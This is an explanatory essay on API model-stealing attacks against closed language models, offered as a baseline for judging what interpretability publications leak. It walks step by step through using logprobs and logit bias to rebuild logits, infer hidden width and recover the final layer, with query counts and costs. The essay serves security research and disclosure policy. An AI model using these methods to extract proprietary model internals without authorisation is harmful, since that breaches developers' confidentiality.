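# API model-stealing attacks as a baseline for judging interpretability leakage

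## What closed models keep secret, and why query access is the comparison

A closed language model is one whose developer sells access to it without releasing the model itself. Customers send text over the internet through an API (application programming interface) and pay for the text that comes back. For most outsiders, the API is their only contact with the model. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are all sold this way.

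Developers of closed models disclose little about them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) note in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training method, and that Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2. The usual reasons are competition, since these models are expensive to train, and safety, since a model is easier to attack when the attacker knows more about it. This secrecy has continued. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on 100 indicators of openness, gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes size and architecture.

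Some developers of closed models also publish interpretability research, which studies how a model works inside. This research might tell a competitor something useful, but competitors can already learn a good deal by paying to query the model through its API. An interpretability disclosure should therefore count as a leak only to the extent that it reveals more than they could learn from those queries.

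### From a prompt to a list of scores

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has roughly 100,000. The model takes a sequence of tokens, scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

The models discussed here are transformers, which are stacks of layers that pass along a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the text. The vector's length, called the hidden dimension or width and written *h*, runs from 4,096 to 8,192 in the LLaMA family. After the last layer, a single matrix called the final projection layer, **W**, turns the hidden vector into one raw score, or logit, per vocabulary token. Carlini and colleagues write the whole model as softmax(**W** · g(p)), where p is the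 prompt and g(p) is the last hidden vector, the output of everything before **W**.

Softmax is the step that turns logits into probabilities: raise *e* to the power of each logit, then divide each result by their sum. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. (Adding the same number to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so probabilities alone fix the logits only relative to one another.)

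**W** has a row for every token and a column for every entry in the hidden vector. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, that makes 32,000 × 8,192, or about 262 million numbers, which is about 0.4% of the model's parameters.

APIs that report probabilities usually report them as logarithms, known as logprobs. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean the token is less likely. In an example from OpenAI's customer guide *Using logprobs* (2023), a model sorts news headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the model gave "Art" a logprob of −0.028 (a probability of 97%) and "Sports" a logprob of −4.278 (1.4%).

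Customers always get the model's text, but what else they get varies. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the current reference page for one of its interfaces, lists an option to return the logprobs of the output tokens. It also lists logit bias, which lets the customer add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before the model picks one. A bias of −100 should in effect ban a token. Support for these options differs by model, particularly among the newer reasoning models. No production API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the complete list of logits, let alone the hidden vector. Logprobs and logit bias were still enough for the attack they published in 2024, which recovered the width of several OpenAI models.

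### What interpretability researchers see

Researchers inside the company can read the hidden vectors directly, at any layer. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations, and a single one often corresponds to no recognisable concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studies Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet while that model was on sale. It starts from the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations, and that they fit in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions almost at right angles to each other. A direction that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept is called a feature.

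A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to find features. Its first layer, the encoder, maps the activation vector to a much longer list of numbers, one per candidate feature, and sets the negative ones to zero. Its second layer, the decoder, approximates the original vector by adding up feature directions, each weighted by its number on the list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and positive numbers on the list, so the network learns to represent each vector with only a few of the many candidate features.

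For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One of the 34 million responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The method gives a far from complete account of the model. The rebuilt vectors captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so up to 35% may be missing, and about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

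Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that individual neurons, the units inside a layer, can serve as a set of features as sparse as the one a sparse autoencoder produces. "Interpretability disclosure" therefore has to cover a wide range, from a sentence describing a finding to a tool that anyone can download.

### Four kinds of secret

A developer has at least four things to hide about a model. The architecture is the model's width, depth (the number of layers) and parameter count. The weights are the learned numbers. Capability is what the model can do, such as write working code. Research insight is knowledge of how to build or improve models in general.

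*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that whoever steals a weight file can run the model at once, with no research of their own. Stealing an insight doesn't give the thief a model to run, but they can apply it to every model they build afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained it before publication could have made each of their later models much more usable. An insight only helps a thief who also has the computing power, data and engineers to act on it.

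These categories overlap somewhat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count new architectural designs as insights, and they note that access to weights can expose some of the innovations that went into them. One workable way to draw the line is to count "this model has a width of 8,192" as a fact about one model's architecture and "this new type of layer halves the cost of training" as an insight.

A channel can leak one of these secrets without leaking the others. A customer who trains a smaller model on a model's answers, which is called distillation, copies capability. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* that this can succeed without recovering any of the original's parameters or training data. The 2024 attack recovered exact widths and, for two older OpenAI models, the final layer, but it did not produce a working model, and Carlini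 and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer. *JudgeStealer* (2026) likewise divides attacks on language models into those that copy functionality and those that recover components. Insights can leak without any queries, and participants in RAND's workshop said that some of the most valuable ones are compact enough to leak in a casual conversation at a party.

So "does this leak the model?" is a poor question until someone says which secret is meant.

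### Copying the answers and copying the function

Even for one kind of secret, a copy can be judged on either accuracy or fidelity. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) drew this distinction for image classifiers in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Accuracy is how often the copy gets the right answer on the task, and fidelity is how often it matches the original's answer, right or wrong. If the original mislabels a husky as a wolf, an accurate copy should label it a husky, while a faithful copy should label it a wolf.

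Functional equivalence is the strictest form of fidelity and means that the copy and the original agree on every possible input. Carlini and colleagues use "fidelity" in roughly this sense for language models. In a fidelity attack, the attacker tries to match the function itself, while in an accuracy attack they try only to match its performance in some domain.

A thief who wants a product to sell wants accuracy and has no use for the original's mistakes. Someone planning an attack on the original wants fidelity, because an input that fools a faithful copy is more likely to fool the original too. Jagielski and colleagues add that a functionally equivalent copy would let its holder inspect the copy's internal representations. That amounts to interpretability research on a model whose developer never agreed to it.

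No number of queries can fully determine a model's weights, because networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function. In the kind of network Jagielski and colleagues studied, one can multiply the weights going into a neuron by a positive number and divide the weights coming out of it by the same number without changing the network's behaviour. Queries reveal only behaviour, so at best they narrow the model down to a family of networks that all behave identically. If a publication reveals a property of the internals that differs between members of that family, outsiders learn something they could not have learned from queries.

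The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues shows that two attacks on a language model can produce copies with nearly equal accuracy but very different fidelity to the original. They sent 1,000 queries to Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model standing in for a closed one, and used the responses to train the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by several methods. Two of the methods reached almost the same accuracy across six tasks, 61.10% and 61.05%. On similarity to the original's responses to open-ended prompts, one scored 0.337 and the other 0.073, probably because the higher-scoring method trains on complete responses while the other keeps only the final answer. The small model could already do many of these tasks before this training, so the accuracy figures do not measure how much it copied. Similarity of wording is also a much weaker test than functional equivalence.

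### What a disclosure adds

A disclosure harms secrecy only to the extent that it adds to what rivals can already learn. If a rival can determine a model's width with $200 of queries, a paper that publishes the width saves the rival $200 and some effort.

The query baseline is what a given rival can learn about a model through the access it already has, at a stated cost and accuracy. Marginal leakage is what a disclosure lets that rival learn beyond the query baseline, or learn at lower cost. A finding that is useless alone can therefore count as leakage if it reduces the number of queries an attack needs. Both measures depend on the rival, because a start-up and a state with its own data centres have different baselines and would do different things with the same paper.

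In early 2024, Carlini and colleagues could recover the hidden dimension, or width, of one version of GPT-3.5 for about $200. They explain in a blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), that Anthropic's models were not vulnerable to this attack because Anthropic had never offered logit bias. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The query baseline therefore differs between companies and changes over time, so any statement of it needs a date.

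An interpretability release can reveal a model's width without stating it. Each feature direction in the autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained has as many entries as the hidden vector it helps to rebuild, so anyone who obtained one direction could find the width of Claude 3 Sonnet by counting its entries. A verbal description of the Golden Gate Bridge feature would not reveal the width. Templeton and colleagues say they left out the model's size, removed the units from certain plots and used a simplified tokenizer, partly for competitive reasons. Given the limits of what Anthropic's API offered, they did have information to protect by leaving these details out.

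Carlini and colleagues already raised this comparison. They end their paper with the open questions of how hazardous attacks like theirs are and whether these attacks threaten developers more than distillation through ordinary access already does. The second question is about an attack's marginal leakage. It is a reasonable question because a rival who wants a competing product may well get more use out of a large number of the model's answers than out of an exact copy of its last layer.

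The same question can be asked about an interpretability disclosure instead of an attack: does publishing the finding help a rival more than the API already does? The answer probably depends on the secret. The baseline is high for capability, because the model's answers are what the developer sells, and low for weights, because the 2024 method recovers only the final layer. For research insight, it varies widely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that outsiders can easily notice some insights, such as the idea of a model that reasons before it answers, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace in the output. Interpretability papers mostly describe internal structure and methods for finding it, which queries reveal poorly. A high baseline for capability therefore does not show that an interpretability paper is harmless, because the paper may reveal a different secret.

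## How output scores reveal a model's width

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens produces 100,000 logits for every prompt, but it computes them all from one hidden vector with only a few thousand entries, so the logits can't all vary independently. A customer who collects enough full sets of logits can work out how many entries the hidden vector has without seeing it.

### Why the logits are tied together

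Multiplying **W** by a hidden vector scales each of **W**'s *h* columns by the matching entry of the vector, then adds the results. Every logit vector the model can produce is therefore a weighted sum of the same *h* columns. These sums all lie in a subspace of at most *h* dimensions, much as all the points on a flat sheet lie in a two-dimensional plane within a three-dimensional room.

A toy model makes this concrete. Its vocabulary has four tokens, A to D, and its width is 2. The rows of **W**, one per token, are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), so the logit of D is twice the first hidden entry minus the second. Three prompts give these results:

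| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose a customer sees only the four logits for each prompt. The first two sets are not multiples of each other, so they need two dimensions. The third set needs no third dimension, because it equals 0.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second. (For token D, that is 0.6 × 0 − 0.2 × 5 = −1.) Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two sets, so the customer can conclude that the width is 2.

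The number of dimensions that a set of vectors spans is the rank of the matrix with those vectors as columns. Let **Q** be the matrix whose columns are the logit vectors for *n* prompts, and let **H** be the matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors for the same prompts. Carlini and colleagues state in a lemma that the rank of **Q** is at most *h*, and that it equals *h* if **W** and **H** both have rank *h*. The upper bound holds because **Q** equals **W** times **H**, and a product of two matrices cannot have a higher rank than either of them.

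If either assumption fails, the model looks narrower than it is. If the three prompts in the toy case had produced the hidden vectors (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), which lie on one line, the customer would have measured a width of 1. The same would happen if the second column of **W** were a multiple of the first. Carlini and colleagues think both failures are very unlikely in a large model queried with random prompts. The customer also needs at least *h* prompts, but doesn't know *h* in advance. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) solve this in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* by adding prompts until the rank stops rising.

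Normalisation could break the second assumption. Many models normalise the hidden vector just before multiplying it by **W**, and one method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes a dimension. The models that Carlini and colleagues surveyed then add a learned offset, which restores the dimension. They used this to test whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm, an alternative that doesn't subtract the average. Subtracting the average logit vector from all the others cancels the offset, so the measured rank falls by one with LayerNorm and stays the same with RMSNorm. The test distinguished the two on open models and showed the LayerNorm drop on OpenAI's ada and babbage.

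### Finding the rank of rounded numbers

Computers store logits with limited precision, and the rounding errors can raise the rank. Suppose that rounding turns the −1 in the toy table into −0.99. Then no mixture of the first two sets gives exactly the third any more, and the literal rank is 3. In a real model, the literal rank would keep rising with almost every new prompt.

Singular values avoid this problem. A singular value decomposition finds the direction in which the collected vectors extend furthest overall, then the direction at right angles to it in which they extend furthest, and so on. Each direction has a singular value that measures how far the data extends along it, and the rank is the number of singular values above zero. The singular values are about 7.6, 3.2 and 0 for the exact toy table, and about 7.6, 3.2 and 0.004 with the rounding error. The third is no longer zero, but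 it is obviously too small to indicate a real dimension.

Carlini and colleagues choose the cutoff by sorting the singular values from largest to smallest and finding the biggest ratio between neighbours. In the toy case, the first value is 2.4 times the second, and the second is about 900 times the third, so the estimated width is 2. A ratio works better than a difference here because the largest difference, between 7.6 and 3.2, would put the width at 1.

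The amount of rounding depends on the model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred from API output that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Coarser rounding makes the spurious singular values larger, which narrows the gap the method relies on.

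Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on open models, whose widths are public. One was Pythia 1.4B, a research model with a width of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, every prompt added a substantial singular value, so they could not determine the width. With more prompts, the number of substantial values stopped growing.

The estimated widths were close to the true ones for five of the six models tested. They were exactly right for Pythia 6.9B (4,096) and the two LLaMA models (4,096 and 8,192), and one too low for Pythia 1.4B (2,047) and GPT-2 XL (1,599). The stated uncertainty was one or two in every case. The Pythia and LLaMA models ran in a 16-bit format, so the method worked despite rounding at that precision.

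The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but gave a reading of 757. Carlini and colleagues examined the model's final hidden vectors directly for 10,000 queries and again found only 757 distinguishable directions. When they ran the model in 64-bit precision, all 768 appeared, but the last dozen or so were so much weaker than the rest that rounding error had hidden them at ordinary precision. So the method had correctly counted the dimensions the model was using, which can be slightly fewer than the number in its specification.

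### Rebuilding logits from a restricted API

This assumes complete logit vectors, which customers could not get directly. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens and let customers apply logit bias to up to 300 tokens. Customers could combine these two features to reconstruct the remaining logits.

The basic trick is to raise a hidden token's score until the API shows it, then compare it with a token that was already visible. Suppose the API shows only the top two tokens for the first prompt in the toy table. C is the most likely, with a logit of 3, and serves as the reference. D is hidden. The customer adds a bias of 10 to D, and the API now reports logprobs of about −0.0014 for D and −7.0014 for C. D leads C by 7 with the bias of 10, so without it D's logit must be 3 below C's, which matches the table.

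A logprob is a logit minus a correction that depends on all the logits at once, and the bias changes this correction. But the correction is the same for every token in a given answer, so it cancels when the customer subtracts one logprob from another. In symbols, if *R* is the reference token, *i* the hidden one and *B* the bias, then

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B,

where *z* stands for the original logits and *y* for the logprobs reported after the bias. An API that shows five tokens leaves room for the reference and four others, so each query yields four logits. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

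Logprobs fix the logits only relative to one another, so each rebuilt vector is still off by an unknown constant. These constants can add a spurious dimension, but subtracting each vector's average from its entries removes them. The toy vectors become (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5), (−0.25, −2.25, 0.75, 1.75) and (−0.25, 0.75, 0.75, −1.25), and the third is still 0.6 of the first minus 0.2 of the second. Finlayson and colleagues prove that softmax preserves the low-dimensional structure in general, so probabilities reveal the width as well as logits do.

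In theory, an attacker can drop the reference and learn five logits per query. Both research groups worked out how, and both found the method numerically unstable. Carlini and colleagues measured the loss of precision by counting how many bits of the rebuilt logits agreed with the true ones. The method with a reference got 23 bits right and used 0.25 queries per logit. The method without one, which should have been faster, got 11.5 bits right and used 0.64 because it had to repeat queries.

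Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API could return slightly different probabilities for the same query, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. To avoid mixing versions of the output, they left two tokens unbiased in every query and used the gap between those two logprobs to identify the version. This takes up one of the four places and requires many repeated queries. They estimate that one full output would take about 133,000 calls instead of 25,000 if the API switches between four versions.

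Logprobs are convenient but not necessary. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had already shown how to recover logits using logit bias alone. The customer sets the model to always output its most likely token, then searches for the smallest bias that makes a chosen token win. That bias is the gap between the chosen token's logit and the top token's. The search takes many queries per token, but Carlini and colleagues developed a more efficient version that recovered 18 correct bits per logit with 3.7 queries. They also showed that a single logprob is enough if the customer can lower a token's logit by 1. This makes the top token very slightly more likely, and the size of the change reveals the lowered token's probability. This method is less precise, at about 6 bits.

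Logit bias is harder to replace. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that the methods from both 2024 papers stop working once a provider removes logit bias.

### How the cost grows

The number of queries depends on how many logits the customer needs, and finding the width takes far fewer than recovering the complete output space. Recovering the output space requires slightly more than *h* vectors, each as long as the vocabulary. For a width of 4,096, a vocabulary of 100,000 and four logits per query, that is about 102 million queries. To find only the width, the customer can collect logits for a subset of the tokens, because the matrix will almost certainly have the same rank as long as the subset has more than *h* tokens. A matrix of roughly 4,096 by 4,096 is enough, which takes about 4.2 million queries.

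Doubling the width therefore quadruples the number of tokens needed to measure it, while vocabulary size hardly matters. If the customer wants the whole output space, the number of tokens is proportional to the width times the vocabulary size. Ellis and colleagues estimate that the single-logprob version takes *h* × vocabulary × (*s* + 2) tokens, where *s* is the length of any standing instructions attached to each query and the 2 covers one input token and one output token. With no such instructions, the same example takes about 820 million tokens.

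Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries further by making the model repeat a token. They gave that token a bias large enough that the model always output it, and gave four others a slightly smaller bias that brought them into the top five. Each time the model output the repeated token, the text so far became a new prompt, and the API returned another five logprobs. A single query with ten repetitions therefore gives as many comparisons as ten prompts. They used this method on OpenAI's models.

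The low-rank structure also reduces the number of API calls needed to recover later outputs. In the toy model, C's logit always equals A's plus B's, and D's is always twice A's minus B's, so anyone who knows this pattern can calculate all four logits for a new prompt from just two. Finlayson and colleagues apply the same idea to real models. For a model resembling GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that recovering a full output takes about 800 calls once the pattern is known, compared with 20,000 for the fastest direct method. One customer could do the expensive first step of finding the pattern and share the result with everyone else.

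### The widths of OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024. These were the only production models they had advance permission to attack.

| Model | Width | Queries | Cost of finding the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 |
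| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 figures, and they agreed and deleted the data. (With more queries the same method recovers most of the information in **W** itself.)

Attacking the small models cost little partly because those models were cheap to use. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a page that lists retired models, gives ada's price as $0.40 per million tokens.

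A model's width can suggest its parameter count if the shapes of similar models are public. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives the shapes of eight models, including one with a width of 1,024 and 350 million parameters and one with a width of 2,048 and 1.3 billion parameters. If ada and babbage follow that pattern, those are their sizes. EleutherAI's *gpt3 model sizes* had suggested the same sizes in 2021 by comparing the API models' scores on standard tests with the scores in the GPT-3 paper, though it noted that the evidence was not ironclad. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, ada scored 51.6%, compared with 54.3% for the 350-million-parameter model, and babbage scored 62.4%, compared with 63.6% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

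For these two models, the attack mainly confirmed a good guess. That guess was possible only because OpenAI had published the shapes and test scores of a whole family of models in 2020. For a closed model with no similar published models, a customer would have much less information to guess from, and an exact width would be worth more.

### A separate estimate for GPT-3.5

Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness independently and did publish an estimate of the width. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, and they put the cost of their findings about GPT-3.5 Turbo at under $1,000. They estimated a width of 4,096, although the singular values they measured dropped somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650, which is 12% to 14% higher.

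The researchers lowered their estimate from about 4,600 to 4,096 for two reasons. First, errors in their code or OpenAI's can only add dimensions, so the measured width is an upper limit. About 500 corrupted outputs could make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600. Second, developers traditionally choose powers of two, and 4,096 is the nearest one below 4,600.

The first reason is sound, but the second is rather weak. The GPT-3 paper lists widths of 1,536, 2,560 and 12,288, and Carlini and colleagues found a width of 1,536 for babbage-002. None of these is a power of two. Ellis and colleagues adjust their own estimates using a looser convention, that widths are multiples of 128, and the only multiple of 128 between 4,600 and 4,650 is 4,608. Corrupted outputs remain a plausible explanation, so 4,608 may not be the right answer, but 4,096 is best treated as an informed guess. The method did give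 exact readings on small Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024. OpenAI confirmed the other group's figures, but this can't settle the matter because those figures are secret and belong to different versions of the model.

Finlayson and colleagues then inferred from the width that the model had around 7 billion parameters, since most known transformers with a width of 4,096 are about that size. They point out that this estimate covers only the parameters active for any one token. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, could have many more in total.

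### From idea to publication

Carlini and colleagues write that they had the idea for the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs of commercial models. They built a working version in November and in December notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day wait, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. A user on OpenAI's developer forum noticed, in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, that logit bias still steered the model's output but no longer altered the reported logprobs. Both research groups released their papers later that month, and Carlini and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in July.

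Until the APIs changed, any customer who thought of the attack could have used it, even if no one had published it. Two groups found it independently within months of each other, which suggests that others could have too. A query baseline based only on published attacks would have been too low throughout this period.

These results are now historical. OpenAI shut down ada and babbage on 4 January 2024, the other three models in the table on 28 September 2026 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 on 23 October 2026. The cheap route through logit bias and logprobs has closed too. But restricting an API does not change the model behind it, so the underlying structure remains. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found similar structure on a larger scale in a wide range of modern models. Their matrices of logits, built from many prompts and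 many possible responses, also had approximately low rank. The size of **W** does not guarantee this, since each response leads the model to new hidden vectors. The researchers could even generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

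## What can be recovered of the final layer, and why the method stops there

The logit vectors that reveal a model's width also contain most of the information in its final layer. They all lie in the subspace that the columns of **W** span, so a customer who collects enough of them can work out this subspace, but can't tell which vectors in it are the actual columns.

### The layer up to an unknown matrix

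In the toy model with four tokens, the logits for the first two prompts were (1, 2, 3, 0) and (3, 1, 4, 5). Placed side by side as columns, they form a matrix the same shape as **W**. Each column is **W** times a hidden vector, so the matrix is **W** times a 2 × 2 matrix, **G**, whose columns are those hidden vectors. The customer knows the product **W** · **G** but neither factor.

For a real model, *h* independent outputs would be enough in principle. Carlini and colleagues collect more to reduce the effect of rounding, and reuse the singular value decomposition that gave the width. The decomposition factors **Q** as **U** · **Σ** · **V**ᵀ, where the columns of **U** are directions and **Σ** holds their singular values. Once the customer discards the directions that come only from rounding, **U** · **Σ** has *h* columns and equals **W** · **G** for some invertible *h*-by-*h* matrix **G**.

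Further queries can't fully determine **G**. Suppose a second toy model had a final matrix with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5), and produced the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.2) for the three prompts. Its logits would match the original model's exactly. In general, multiplying every hidden vector by an invertible matrix **S** and **W** by the inverse of **S** leaves the logits unchanged.

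This protects **W** because a transformer can produce the altered hidden vectors, as Carlini and colleagues prove. The last hidden vector is a sum of contributions from all the layers, and each layer begins and ends with a matrix multiplication. Changing those matrices to match **S** gives a transformer that uses different coordinates throughout but returns the same outputs. Normalisation limits the choice of **S** because it rescales a vector according to its length, which most matrices change. Rotations preserve length (as do reflections, which count as rotations here), so even unlimited queries can determine **W** only up to a rotation.

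### How much of the model this is

Of the 262 million numbers in LLaMA 65B's final layer, the 8,192 × 8,192 matrix **G** leaves about 67 million undetermined. The attack therefore determines about 195 million, or 0.3% of the model's parameters. The undetermined share of the layer is the width divided by the vocabulary size. That is 26% for LLaMA 65B but 1.5% for babbage-002, which has a width of 1,536 and a vocabulary of about 101,000.

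An extracted matrix can look nothing like **W** and still be correct, so Carlini and colleagues align the two before comparing them. They find the *h*-by-*h* matrix that brings the extracted layer as close as possible to the true one, then compute the root mean square of the remaining differences. This comparison requires the true weights, so it can only be used to check the attack. For LLaMA 65B, the alignment has 32,000 equations for every 8,192 unknowns, so it could not make an unrelated matrix fit.

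On six open models, the error ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006. A randomly initialised matrix differed from the true weights by 0.02, at least 30 times as much. The error for OpenAI's ada was within the open models' range, and babbage's was slightly above it.

| Model | Error after alignment | Cost of extracting the layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 0.0007 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not run | $2,000 (estimate) |
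| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not run | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers did not extract the final layer from the GPT-3.5 models, to keep those weights secure. They instead estimated the cost of doing so from the models' widths. For each model, the estimate is ten times what they paid to find the width.

### Narrowing the unknown to a rotation

The customer can also use normalisation to learn more about **G**. RMSNorm divides each hidden vector by the root mean square of its entries, so the vectors all have the same length and lie on a sphere. Multiplying by **W** stretches the sphere more in some directions than in others, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse. Only some choices of **G** turn that ellipsoid back into a sphere, and any two of them differ by a rotation.

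A rotation in 8,192 dimensions has about 33.6 million free numbers, so narrowing **G** to a rotation would halve what remains unknown for LLaMA 65B. Because rotations preserve lengths and angles, the customer could also work out how similar any two tokens' rows in **W** are, which an arbitrary **G** hides.

The difficulty is finding the ellipsoid. Five points determine an ellipse in a plane, and *h*(*h* + 3)/2 points determine an ellipsoid in *h* dimensions. For a width of 4,096, that means 8,394,752 outputs, whereas finding the subspace takes only about 4,096.

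Carlini and colleagues described this method and showed that it works on Pythia-14M, a very small open model. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) analyzes how it scales with the model's width, *h*. The number of queries grows as *h*³ log *h*, because the attacker needs about *h*² outputs, each output takes about *h* queries if the API shows only a few logprobs at a time, and the prompts have to get slightly longer as the short ones run out. Fitting the ellipsoid means solving about *h*² equations in *h*² unknowns, which takes about *h*⁶ steps with standard methods. Doubling the width multiplies the queries by a little more than 8 and the computation by 64.

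The researchers recovered the ellipsoid of a language model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64, and the result closely matched the true parameters. The estimated stretches were slightly too small because normalisation adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which leaves the hidden vectors just inside the sphere. In some small models, this constant had made the 2024 method return a surface that was not an ellipsoid, so they used an algorithm that can only return ellipsoids.

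For larger models, they estimated the cost of the queries from OpenAI's prices in September 2025.

| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | 10,813,574 | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo's price | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 |

The last row is hypothetical, since Llama 3 70B is an open model. Computation was the other obstacle. The researchers timed the fit in up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors and extrapolated that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they warn that this is only a rough indication. Graphics processors did not have enough memory for large fits, and approximate methods ruined the accuracy. The researchers know of no shortcut but can't rule one out.

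"Infeasible" is probably more accurate for a university group than for a state or a large AI company. Solving 33.6 million linear equations directly takes about 2.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, fewer than training a 70-billion-parameter model. Storing the equations would take about 9 petabytes, a large but conceivable amount of memory. It is less certain that the fit would stay accurate at that size, since the researchers checked its accuracy on a real model only at width 64.

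The attacker might also exploit how providers store weights. Providers often round each weight of a large model to 4 or 8 bits, which allows only 16 or 256 values. Carlini and colleagues point out that in principle only one choice of **G** would give a matrix containing only allowed values. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so no one knows an efficient method for every case, although particular cases may be easier. But Finlayson and colleagues note that providers generally don't round the final layer this way. A disclosure about the model's internals could also narrow the choices of **G**.

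### Why the next layer is out of reach

Once customers have **W** · **G**, they can convert any full set of logits back into the last hidden vector, though in unknown coordinates. They might then try to repeat the attack on the previous layer, treating these vectors as its outputs.

The method stops at the final layer because the earlier layers are not linear. The attack on the final layer's matrix, **W**, relies on the fact that multiplying by a matrix preserves weighted sums. If one hidden vector is the sum of two others, its logits are the sum of theirs. A nonlinear step such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, breaks this relationship. The vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) add up to (0, 0), but ReLU turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1). The rank of the outputs then no longer gives the number of inputs to the layer. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way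 around this.

Researchers have extracted entire small ReLU networks with a different method, changing the input very slightly and measuring how the output responds. Carlini and colleagues give several reasons it doesn't work on production language models. Customers can only send whole tokens, so they can't make tiny changes to the input. The models are also orders of magnitude larger, they use nonlinear functions other than ReLU and components such as attention, and their APIs return outputs with limited precision.

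### Learning attention from ideal queries

Theorists have recently asked what an attacker could recover with much better access. They study attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. An attention head scores each token against the final token, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes a weighted average.

Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* that an attacker can recover a single attention head exactly. In their model, a "token" can be any list of *h* real numbers, and the output is a single number. The parameters are an *h*-by-*h* matrix that sets the scores and a vector that turns the weighted average of the tokens into the output.

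With *h* = 1, both parameters are single numbers, *m* and *v*. A token sent alone gets all the weight, so if the attacker sends the token 1, the output is *v*. Suppose *v* is 2. The attacker then sends the sequence 2, 1. If the first token has weight *a*, the output is 2 + 2*a*, so an output of 3.46 means *a* is 0.73. The weight depends only on the difference between the two tokens' scores, which here is *m*. Undoing the softmax gives *m* = log(0.73/0.27), which is about 1.

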